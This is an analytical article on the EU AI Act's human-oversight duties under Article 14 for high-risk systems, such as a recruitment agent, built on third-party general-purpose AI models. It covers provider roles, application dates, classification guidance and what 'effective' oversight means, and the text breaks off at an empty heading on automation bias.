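# Human oversight under the EU AI Act for high-risk systems built on general-purpose AI models

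## The oversight duties and how products are built on general-purpose models

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act bans some practices, requires transparency about others, and sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk AI systems". A system is high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a certain type of regulated product under Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. Article 14, on human oversight, requires whoever develops a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand, monitor, override and stop it.

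The 2021 proposal already had an article on human oversight, but it had no chapter on general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations. Companies now build recruitment tools and other high-risk products on a language model that another company trains, hosts and updates, and some of these products take many steps without asking anyone. Article 14, which covers human oversight, applies to these products as it does to any other high-risk system, but it is much less clear how a company can comply when the model making the judgments belongs to another company.

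### Systems, models and the people around them

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date, describes the law as regulating AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. The European Commission's online edition of *Article 3* defines both terms. An AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. A general-purpose AI model is one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream systems. The model becomes part of a system once someone adds other components, such as an interface.

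The Act calls the makers of both general-purpose models and high-risk systems "providers", so this section uses separate names for them. The model provider supplies the general-purpose model. The system provider develops the high-risk AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, and the overseer is the person the deployer assigns to watch over it. One company can hold several of these roles, and a deployer can become a system provider without meaning to.

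*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model involves two regulated objects, the model and the system. Chapter V of the Act governs the model and binds the model provider. Chapter III governs the system if it is high-risk, and places separate duties on the system provider and the deployer. The human oversight requirement, Article 14, is in Chapter III, so it does not bind the model provider.

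Supervision is divided in a similar way. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, while national authorities normally supervise the systems that other companies build on them. Where one company or group makes both the model and the system, the Commission's AI Office takes over supervision of the system too, with some exceptions. That rule comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

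### A recruitment agent

Suppose a software company sells employers an agent for hiring. An agent usually means an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal by using software tools, with little or no approval between steps. This one reads job applications, ranks the candidates, books interviews with the top ones and sends rejections to the rest. It runs on a large language model that a third company hosts. The software company is the system provider, the model's host is the model provider, the employer is the deployer, and one of the employer's recruiters is the overseer.

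The product is close to a common type. Nannini and colleagues list recruitment among the main categories of agent on the market, and give its typical actions as screening CVs, ranking candidates, scheduling interviews through a calendar and drafting rejection emails. The agent in this example also sends the emails, which matters a good deal for oversight because they reach candidates without waiting for a recruiter.

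The agent is almost certainly high-risk. Point 4(a) of Annex III, as given in *AI Act Documents*, an online edition of the law, covers AI systems for recruiting or selecting people and expressly includes analysing and filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment* page, a set of worked examples, treats a tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters are free to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. The page treats systems that only schedule interviews or only acknowledge applications by email as exempt.

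Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the software company could not split its product into a high-risk ranking module and several exempt ones if those components jointly influence a decision about a person. The draft treats such components as one system and extends this principle to agentic systems that work through linked actions. Functions keep their exemption only if they are genuinely separable and their outputs do not materially influence the examination of an individual case. Merely adding a human reviewer would not take the product out of the high-risk category either, because the draft treats human involvement as a requirement for high-risk systems. The guidelines are a consultation text from May 2026, so the wording may change, but the reasoning closely follows the Act's focus on intended purpose, meaning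 the use for which the provider intends the system.

The Act does not define "agent". In its answer to the question *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says no new definition is necessary, because an agent typically contains at least one general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Nannini and colleagues reach the same result from the definition of an AI system. "Varying levels of autonomy" covers everything from an agent that seeks approval before each action to one that never does, adaptiveness fits an agent that accumulates memory, and influence on an environment fits an agent that sends email. The Commission adds that its regulatory considerations on agents are "only preliminary". The Digital Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only once and does not define it. The term appears under emerging technologies in a list of technology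 codes for the bodies that certify AI systems.

So the agent is inside the law. What remains open is what its provider has to do differently because it is an agent.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's online edition of *Article 14* reflects the 2026 amendments, which did not change the article. Under the basic duty in paragraph 1, a high-risk AI system must be designed and developed, with appropriate human-machine interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. Because this duty concerns how the product is made, a provider cannot meet it merely by adding a contract term that tells the employer to be careful.

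Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in both normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The paragraph gives particular weight to risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. In hiring, the obvious right at stake is freedom from discrimination. A foreseeable misuse might be an employer letting the agent reject hundreds of people without anyone opening the list.

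Under paragraph 3, the measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. An agent that sends emails on its own should therefore need stronger measures than a tool that prints a ranking. The provider may use either or both of two types of measure. It can build a measure into the system before marketing it, when technically feasible, such as a hold on every rejection email until the recruiter releases it. It can also identify a measure in advance for the deployer to carry out, such as having a second recruiter re-read a sample of rejected applications each week.

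Paragraph 4 is the most specific. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output;
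- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

Points (a) to (c) concern what the overseer knows, and points (d) and (e) concern what the overseer can do. For the recruiter, the first three mean noticing when the agent starts to score career breaks harshly, not trusting a ranked list just because it looks neat, and interpreting a score of 62 correctly. The last two mean moving a candidate back up the list and stopping a run halfway through. Article 3 defines dozens of terms, but not "human oversight" or "safe state".

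Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 14 do not require a person to approve each output. Under paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions for some policing and border uses. No such rule applies to recruitment, so an agent does not breach Article 14 merely by sending rejections without prior approval. The question is whether the recruiter can actually use the other oversight powers.

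Overseers rely on measures required by neighbouring articles. Article 9 requires the system provider to manage risks, Article 12 requires automatic logging, and Article 13 requires instructions for use that explain the system to the deployer. Under the European Commission's online edition of *Article 26*, the deployer must follow those instructions and assign overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if there are signs of a serious risk, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

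### When the duties start

These duties do not apply yet. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including the recruitment agent, and to 2 August 2028 for systems that are Annex I products or part of one. Its recitals give two main reasons for the delay, which are that the technical standards explaining how providers should comply were late and that national authorities were not set up on time. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, so the model's supplier already has duties under the Act, while the company that turns the model into a hiring tool does not yet have an oversight duty under Article 14.

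The Official Journal, where EU law is published, records that Parliament adopted its position on the Digital Omnibus on 16 June 2026 and the Council adopted its decision on 29 June. The adopted text (European Parliament, 2026) confirms Parliament's June vote. The Omnibus was signed on 8 July, published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's research service gives the adoption date as 29 May, but that is wrong, since the Official Journal is the authoritative source.

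The Digital Omnibus changed where Article 14 applies but not its text. Some Annex I products, such as those in civil aviation, were already covered by their own sectoral law and largely exempt from the Act's high-risk requirements. The Omnibus added machinery to this group, and the Commission must write matching requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For the other Annex I products, the Commission can now limit individual duties, including Article 14, where the product law already protects people equally well, but neither change affects recruitment.

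A high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it stays outside them until its design changes significantly. If a software company sells the first copy of an AI agent in November 2027, it can go on selling the same type and model afterwards without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays the same. That condition is awkward for a product whose central component is replaced every few months by another company. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

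### Inside the product

A large language model takes in text and returns text. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are the many numbers set during training, and on the text it receives, called the prompt. Usually it also depends partly on chance, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The model itself keeps nothing from one request to the next, and it cannot send an email or open a calendar. Ordinary software around the model gives the recruitment agent its memory and its access to email and calendars.

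When an application arrives, that software, called orchestration software, assembles a prompt from the software company's standing instructions, the employer's job description, a list of available tools, and the text of the application. Often it first searches a database, for instance of the employer's hiring criteria, and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, a step called retrieval. It then sends the prompt over the internet to the model provider's servers.

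The model may return a score with a few sentences of reasons. It may also return a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the details to give it, such as "calendar" with a candidate's name and Tuesday at ten. The orchestration software reads the tool call, carries it out or refuses to, adds the result to the prompt and sends the full prompt back to the model. This loop repeats until the model returns a final answer or the software reaches a limit set by its developers. The software provides memory in a similar way, by saving notes, such as "this employer prefers morning interviews", and adding them to later prompts.

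| Part | Its work in the recruitment agent | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Turns each prompt into a score, a text or a tool call | Model provider; the system provider only chooses the model and the settings on offer |
| Prompt | Carries instructions, job description and application | System provider, although employer and applicants write part of the text |
| Retrieval | Finds hiring criteria and earlier records | System provider builds the search; the employer usually owns the documents |
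| Orchestration software | Builds prompts, executes tool calls, runs the loop, writes logs | System provider |
| Tools | Applicant database, calendar, email | System provider decides what the agent may call; the employer or other companies run the tools |
| Memory | Stores notes for later prompts | Usually the system provider |

The divisions in the table are typical, but contracts can change them. Some model providers also offer to run the loop, store the memory or host certain tools on their own servers. A system provider that accepts has less work to do but gives up some of its control.

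The important moment for oversight comes between a tool call and its execution. The model can only request that a rejection be sent. The orchestration software sends it, and the software company can make that software wait, prompt the recruiter, keep a record or stop. The company can therefore build much of what points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) require without changing the model. Points (a) and (c) are harder to meet because the recruiter has to understand results from the model, the only part the company did not make.

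### Four difficulties

Opacity is the oldest of these problems. Nobody, including the model provider, can tell from the weights why one candidate scored 62 and another 71. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page uses hiring to explain why the law exists, noting that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system reached a decision and therefore hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. A language model can give reasons for its score, but those reasons are more output from the same process and may not match whatever produced the number. A recruiter therefore has to understand the system's limits and interpret its output correctly without a reliable explanation of the score.

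The model provider may later improve the model without changing its name, or retire the fixed version on which the software company ran its tests. The agent's screens and instructions stay the same, but its scores may have shifted in ways that no one at the employer has been told to look for. The recruiter's knowledge of the agent's weaknesses may be out of date, and the software company has to consider whether the product it sells is still the one it assessed before marketing.

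An agent that acts in many steps raises a different problem. Suppose the agent works through 400 applications overnight, misreads one hiring criterion early on, saves the misreading to memory and applies it to every later candidate. By nine in the morning it has booked ten interviews and sent 390 rejections. Article 14 lets the recruiter reverse an output, but the emails have already reached the candidates, and the recruiter can only send a second email to correct the first. If the recruiter had pressed a stop button at three in the morning, some candidates would have received an answer and others would not, and it is unclear whether that counts as a safe state.

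Finally, the software company must give the employer an honest account of the agent's abilities and limits, but it cannot produce all the facts itself. It depends on the model provider to say what went into the training, which failures earlier tests revealed, and when the next version will arrive. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and access needed for compliance, but a small software company rarely sets the terms with the provider of a large model.

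## Which company must design the oversight

Article 14 applies to the system provider, which in the running example is the software company. The employer would have to design the hold on rejection emails and the stop button if it had built the agent itself, as would the model provider if it had sold the agent ready-made. Which company counts as the system provider depends mostly on the system's intended purpose.

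### Intended purpose

Article 3(12) of the Act defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this purpose in its instructions for use, promotional and sales materials, other statements and technical documentation. The Act uses the term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for uses outside the intended purpose that the provider should foresee.

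An Annex III system is high-risk only if its intended purpose includes one of the listed uses, so its purpose determines whether Article 14 applies. The purpose also largely determines which company must comply, because the company that gives a system a high-risk purpose usually becomes its provider. The provider must assess whether the system is high-risk before marketing it.

This is easy for the recruitment agent, since the brochure says the agent will rank applicants. It is much harder for a general chat assistant whose brochure says it will help every team in the company.

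Under the European Commission's draft classification guidelines, a system would be high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses in its contracts, usage policy, marketing and documentation. The Commission would then count high-risk uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where the system's capabilities make those uses feasible and reasonably foreseeable. For example, it is easy to foresee that people will use a language model to review CVs.

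Excluding a use only in the terms of service does not help a provider whose marketing invites that use. If the terms forbid using the system for employment decisions but the product page shows a recruiter asking it for the five best applicants, the product page takes precedence. The Commission wants limitations "clearly, concretely, and coherently described across all materials".

This is somewhat hard to reconcile with the definition, because a foreseeable use that the provider did not intend is misuse, a distinction the Commission repeats in the same draft. The two positions are compatible only if a provider that sells a product for every use is taken to intend every use. A footnote in the draft's chapter on recruitment limits this reasoning. A system for evaluating tenders does not become a recruitment system merely because it could assess a self-employed bidder, as long as it does not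 actually select or evaluate that person. The difference seems to be that the tender system has its own stated purpose, while the general assistant has no stated purpose that excludes hiring.

The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. It does not appear to have adopted them by early December. The final text will not be binding either, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably still use it as a starting point when they apply the Act.

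### Three ways to become a provider

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not develop. Paragraph 1 of *Article 25*, as amended and published online by the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, lists three ways a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party can do so.

Under point (a), a company becomes the provider if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. For example, a staffing agency becomes the provider if it resells the recruitment agent under its own brand. The point allows for contracts that allocate the obligations differently, which is useful here because the agency may have no access to the orchestration software and so could not add a stop button.

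Point (b) covers a substantial modification to a high-risk system, roughly a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not anticipate it. The retailer would then have to design the oversight for a system that another company largely built.

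Under point (c), a company becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes the system high-risk, even without technical modifications. This expressly includes general-purpose systems.

In all three situations, the original provider stops being the provider of that specific system. It must normally help the new provider, but not if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

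### Four ways to get a recruitment agent

| How the employer gets it | System provider | Who supervises the system provider |
|---|---|---|
| Buys it from a software company that built it on a hosted model | Software company | National authority |
| Builds it for itself on a hosted model | Employer | National authority |
| Uses a general assistant to rank CVs | The assistant's maker or the employer, depending mainly on the maker's materials | AI Office if the maker is the system provider and also makes the model; otherwise normally a national authority |
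| Buys it finished from the model provider | Model provider | AI Office |

**A vendor builds it.** Schnurr discusses almost exactly this case, in which a company uses a programming interface to send a general-purpose system a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, then returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes a provider under point (c) because it has given a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose. If the vendor calls a bare model instead, there is no earlier AI system whose purpose it could change, so it is a provider under the ordinary definition in Article 3. Either way, the vendor has the Article 14 duties.

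**The employer builds it.** An employer that never sells its agent still has a system provider's duties, because under Article 3 putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. The same is true if a contractor writes the software and the employer runs it under its own name. The employer is also the deployer, so it must both design the stop button and train the recruiters who may need to press it. Because it controls the orchestration software, it can build the controls its recruiters ask for.

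**The employer uses a general assistant on CVs.** An employer may buy an assistant for all its staff without ever deciding to use AI in hiring. A recruiter may then paste in forty CVs and ask for summaries, or for the best five.

Whether this use is high-risk depends on what the recruiter asks for. The Commission's draft treats sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory work, and a tool that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the recruitment category. Scoring candidates, matching them to a job description, and producing competence profiles that shape the shortlist are all high-risk. It is enough for the output to appreciably influence the hiring decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job. Asking for the best five candidates is therefore high-risk. Summaries are harder to classify, because condensing a CV also determines which details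 the recruiter sees. Schnurr finds the law unclear both for summaries and for systematic comparisons of candidates' skills and experience, although the draft suggests that any comparison that rates people is high-risk.

Which company must design the oversight depends on how the assistant's maker described its product. Point (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk. If the maker advertised the assistant for hiring, or for any use without limit, the assistant was high-risk from the start on the Commission's reading. The maker is then the system provider, and the employer is only a deployer. If the maker clearly and consistently excluded hiring, an employer that adopts the assistant as its screening tool changes its purpose and becomes the provider. The employer must then build oversight into a product whose inner workings it cannot change, and the maker has no duty to help because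 it excluded that use. The employer's only sensible options are probably to stop using the assistant for screening or to buy a tool made for that purpose.

A maker that wrongly treated its assistant as low-risk could argue that the assistant "has not been classified as high-risk", in the words of point (c), and that the duty therefore passed to the employer. A court would probably resist that reading, which would reward the maker for its mistake, but the wording does not rule it out. It is also unclear how much pasting by individual recruiters amounts to a change of purpose by the employer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which are meant to explain when each of the three points applies.

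Agents create another gap. Schnurr considers a general-purpose system to which the provider adds tools and planning. The system then contributes to high-risk purposes inside a company, even though nobody deployed it for those purposes. For instance, an assistant told to clear the backlog in the jobs inbox might start rejecting the weaker applicants. Schnurr argues that point (c) suits such systems badly because it presupposes that somebody made a deliberate choice. The Commission's approach to systems marketed without limits on their use could still make the assistant's maker responsible, but only if the maker's materials did not rule out hiring.

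Article 75(2), which the Digital Omnibus left in place, concerns general-purpose systems that deployers can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. A national authority with sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules must work with the AI Office to evaluate the system.

**The model provider sells the finished agent.** In this case, one company has the duties for both the model and the high-risk system, and it cannot blame a supplier for withholding information about the model. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers providers, wherever established, that market AI systems in the EU.

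The AI Office takes over supervision when one company or group makes both the model and the system. The new Article 75(1), as given in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes exceptions for Annex I products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions provide. Recruitment is not among the exceptions, so the AI Office would supervise the agent's design. It would also supervise an agent built into a designated very large online platform, whoever trained the model.

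The employer stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the same undertaking as the provider. If nobody stops a bad run, the AI Office would examine whether the stop button worked, and the national authority would examine whether the recruiter had the training and authority to press it. A national authority that suspects that the design is at fault can send the AI Office a reasoned request, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

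### When fine-tuning makes a company a model provider

The software company may want to fine-tune the hosted model, which means training it further, for example on past applications ranked by experienced recruiters. This can make the company a model provider too, but only if the modification is significant under the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, issued in July 2025.

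The guidelines measure significance by computing power. As an indicative threshold, a company becomes a model provider if its further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a fixed number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training. It is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models, and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other models.

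A recruitment vendor will almost never come near this threshold. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the threshold is a third of that, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning the whole model on 50 million tokens of hiring data takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one hundred-thousandth of the threshold. Even the lower of the two fixed numbers is about a thousand times the compute used for fine-tuning.

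A company that did cross the threshold would have a model provider's duties only for its own modification. Its Article 14 duties would stay the same, because as the system provider it is already responsible for the whole agent. But if it counts as the provider of both the modified model and the agent, the AI Office would seem to replace the national authority as its supervisor.

### Why a human in the loop does not change the category

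Under the Commission's draft, adding a human reviewer does not take a product out of the high-risk category, because a tool for ranking applicants has the same purpose whether or not someone checks the ranking. The opposite rule would also be circular, because a provider that met Article 14's human oversight requirement would no longer be subject to it.

Human involvement can matter indirectly, through an exemption in Article 6(3) that the Commission calls the filter. A listed system is exempt if it only:

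- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of a completed human activity;
- detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepares for an assessment.

The recruiter's role may help to show that the system's own task is as small as the provider claims. A tool that puts CVs into a searchable database qualifies for the filter, as does one that checks a lawyer's registration with the bar. An agent that ranks candidates does not qualify, however diligent the recruiter is. Ranking candidates also involves profiling, which the filter never covers. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work.

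One Commission example is a tool that gives applicants a risk score after a background check. A person formally reviews each file, but in high-volume hiring the employer may have moved "high risk" candidates down the list or removed them before that review. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk.

### Does this catch too much?

Schnurr objects that a low threshold for changing a system's purpose could turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems, since general-purpose systems are made for many uses. An employer whose HR staff compare CVs in a chat window would then have the same design duties as a company that sells hiring software. Schnurr thinks this could run counter to the Act's proportionate, risk-based approach. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper, and Microsoft sells a general assistant to employers, but the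 argument does not depend on their involvement.

Makers of assistants could make a similar complaint about the approach to marketing. Article 14(3) requires oversight measures that match the context of use. A maker whose assistant counts as high-risk because it is open to every use would have to design oversight for hiring, credit scoring and exam marking together, without knowing which use a customer intends. Makers cannot count on the filter either. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the filter could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

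The draft's wording on agents is a further concern. One paragraph denies the filter to any system that is "part of complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without mentioning what those systems do. Read literally, this means that even a module that acknowledges receipt of applications would be high-risk if it were part of an agent. Another paragraph limits the principle to linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose, and Arthur Cox, another law firm, summarises the draft in that narrower sense. The Commission almost certainly intends the narrower reading, but the final text should make this explicit.

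The Commission justifies the recruitment category by pointing out that hiring is the main way into the labour market and that recruiters hold far more power and information than candidates. A rejected applicant is harmed just as much when the ranking comes from a general-purpose chat assistant. If a maker could advertise its assistant to recruiters while disclaiming hiring in the terms of service, nobody would have designed oversight for that use, even though the maker could have built it once for all its customers. Makers can avoid the duty to design oversight by excluding hiring in practice as well as in their terms. Annex III is also an exhaustive list, and the draft exempts some recruitment tools, such as one that only writes job descriptions from criteria a recruiter has set.

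This is persuasive as an answer to the makers, because they write the marketing and control the software. It is much less persuasive for an employer that becomes a provider because its recruiters used an assistant in a way the maker had forbidden. That employer can change neither the model nor the orchestration software, so the provider's duties mostly give it a reason to ban the practice. A ban may well be right for ranking CVs in a chat window, but it looks excessive for a recruiter who only wants a long CV condensed to a page, and the draft does not clearly settle whether that use would also make the employer a provider.

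## What effective oversight means in law and how to test it

A software company that accepts its role as system provider still has to decide how good its oversight must be. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively" but sets no numerical threshold. Three other phrases in the article adjust this requirement, and a company whose product runs on an opaque model has an obvious interest in reading them leniently.

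### The qualifying words

The word "effectively" comes from paragraph 1. The Act does not define it, but paragraph 2 makes reducing risk the purpose of oversight, so the natural measure is how much harm oversight prevents. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) similarly treats effectiveness as the standard for legal assessment and argues that the requirement becomes meaningless if nobody checks whether a measure achieved its aim.

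*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines an overseer as someone systematically prepared and placed to monitor an AI system and intervene, so as to substantially reduce its risks. Under this definition, a recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection without judging any of them is not an overseer, but one who monitors the system as it runs and can halt it may be, even without approving individual decisions. Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, and treats their check as part of the oversight measures. The paper therefore goes too far when it says that an overseer is never a necessary link in the ordinary chain of decisions.

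*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more detailed account. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan, Uth and colleagues, 2025), it sets four conditions for an effective overseer: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. For the recruiter, that roughly means controls that work, enough information to recognise a wrong rejection, enough time and rest to act on it, and a wish to find errors rather than finish quickly. The software company can supply most of the controls and information. Time, rest and motivation depend largely on the employer, which helps to explain why paragraph 1 requires only that people *can* oversee the system effectively.

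Paragraph 3 requires measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This can allow lighter measures for modest products, but it also requires stronger ones for an agent that sends emails on its own. Context matters too. A screen that lists every rejection may be adequate for an employer with 20 applicants a month but nearly useless for one with 400 a night.

The phrase "when technically feasible" appears only in paragraph 3(a), on measures that the provider builds into the system. It is absent from paragraph 1 and from paragraph 3(b), on measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider that cannot build a measure in therefore has to look for one that the deployer can carry out. For example, if no display can show why an applicant scored 62, the instructions might require a recruiter to read every application close to the cut-off without seeing the score.

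The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to all five abilities in paragraph 4, so the provider can fit them to the product. For example, a tool that returns one score on request hardly needs an elaborate stopping procedure. But paragraph 4 begins "For the purpose of implementing paragraphs 1, 2 and 3". The five abilities exist to make oversight effective, so it would be odd to use their qualifier to defend oversight that does not work.

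Recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 14 Human Oversight* reproduces, also uses a qualifier, saying that oversight measures should guarantee "where appropriate" that the system has built-in constraints it cannot override and that it responds to its human operator. Such constraints seem appropriate for any agent that can send email.

### Does an opaque model excuse the provider?

The software company could build an argument for relief on the opacity of the model:

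1. Article 14 requires built-in measures only when technically feasible, and the overseer's abilities only as appropriate and proportionate.
2. No available tool gives a reliable explanation of a large language model's score.
3. A feature that lets the recruiter understand the score is therefore not technically feasible.
4. The law does not require the impossible.
5. The company therefore owes nothing under the parts of Article 14 that concern understanding the system and interpreting its output.

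Premise 2 is mostly right, and a small software company could not change that by spending more. If Article 14 required a faithful account of every score, nobody could comply. The text does give the company some help. Under paragraph 4(c), the overseer interprets the output "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available", and under Article 8 the state of the art counts in judging compliance.

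The conclusion still doesn't follow. If an explanation feature isn't feasible, one built-in measure is unavailable, but paragraph 1 still applies and the employer can still take its own measures. Paragraph 4(a) also concerns the capacities and limitations of the *system*. A recruiter can learn from test results that the agent underrates people with career breaks without knowing how the model's weights produce that effect.

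The software company chose the model. It could have used a simple tool that adds up points for listed qualifications, whose rankings can be explained completely. The Act does not specify whether feasibility refers to the product as designed or to the products the company could have designed instead. If it refers only to the product as designed, a company would lighten its duties by picking a component that is harder to oversee, and a court would probably be reluctant to reward that.

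The opposite argument is that nobody may sell what people cannot oversee:

1. A provider may market a high-risk system only if it meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14.
2. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively, and makes no exception for feasibility.
3. People cannot effectively oversee a system if they do not understand how it reaches its outputs.
4. Nobody understands this for a large language model.
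5. Nobody may therefore market a high-risk system built on one.

Premises 1 and 2 are well grounded in the Act and match how product safety law generally works. A manufacturer that cannot find a workable guard for a saw may not sell the saw without one. Premise 3 is weak, because a recruiter who re-reads an application can often see that a rejection is wrong without knowing how the agent reached it. The argument also implies that Article 14 prohibits high-risk systems built on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council are unlikely to have intended that, since they added a whole chapter on general-purpose models and Article 25 expressly covers general-purpose systems that become high-risk.

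A narrower version of this argument seems to be the best reading of the article. If overseers still fail to prevent most of the serious harm after the provider has built in what it can and given the employer sensible measures for the rest, the oversight is not effective and the provider may not sell the system for that purpose. This reading allows an opaque model, but the provider has to compensate for what the recruiter cannot understand, for instance by holding rejections until a person releases them or by limiting the agent to ranking candidates.

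*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that paragraph 4 assumes a framework of control that is difficult to establish for agents in practice. Whether that is true of a particular product is largely an empirical question. The software company will normally have to answer it alone, because under Article 43 providers of recruitment systems carry out the conformity assessment without an outside body.

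### Overseers who take the blame

Melanie Fink, an associate professor of European law at Leiden University, wrote the chapter on Article 14 in a commentary on the Act published in May 2026. According to Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), which describes the chapter and a podcast interview, Fink groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. A recruiter who needs a manager's signature for each override has little authority. A recruiter who has an hour to review 390 rejections before interviews start has a poor working environment, even if the software is good.

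Discussing civil servants, Fink warns mainly about people who are formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions but lack the understanding or time to influence them. Fink describes this as setting the human up for failure. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's phrase to a reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day from a loan-servicing agent and approves its account freezes. That leaves 96 seconds per proposal in an eight-hour day without breaks. The work treats the approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed, and it holds that the company remains accountable under data protection law.

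The AI Act is consistent with this, since it places duties on providers and deployers and none on the overseer personally. But an employer could still blame the recruiter whose name is in the log, or a software company present the same log in its defence when a rejected applicant complains. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) summarises Ben Green's work on government algorithms, which found that oversight policies generally fail to fix an algorithm's fundamental flaws while giving it legitimacy and protecting vendors and agencies from accountability.

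Part of the problem is how Article 14 defines the overseer's job. Schwemer and Koivisto (2025) complain in *A Warm Body in the Loop* that it gives overseers so many tasks that it presumes almost superhuman capacities. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses several assumptions that people wrongly make about oversight, including that operators have the authority to decide, that they have suitable means to override the system, and that explainable AI improves their oversight.

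Fink thinks that people are not very good at checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, but can give those affected a hearing. For the recruitment agent, this favours a named recruiter whom rejected applicants can contact and who can reopen a file. This would be worthwhile, but it can't replace checking, because most rejected applicants have no way of knowing whether the agent misread their CV.

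### Automation bias

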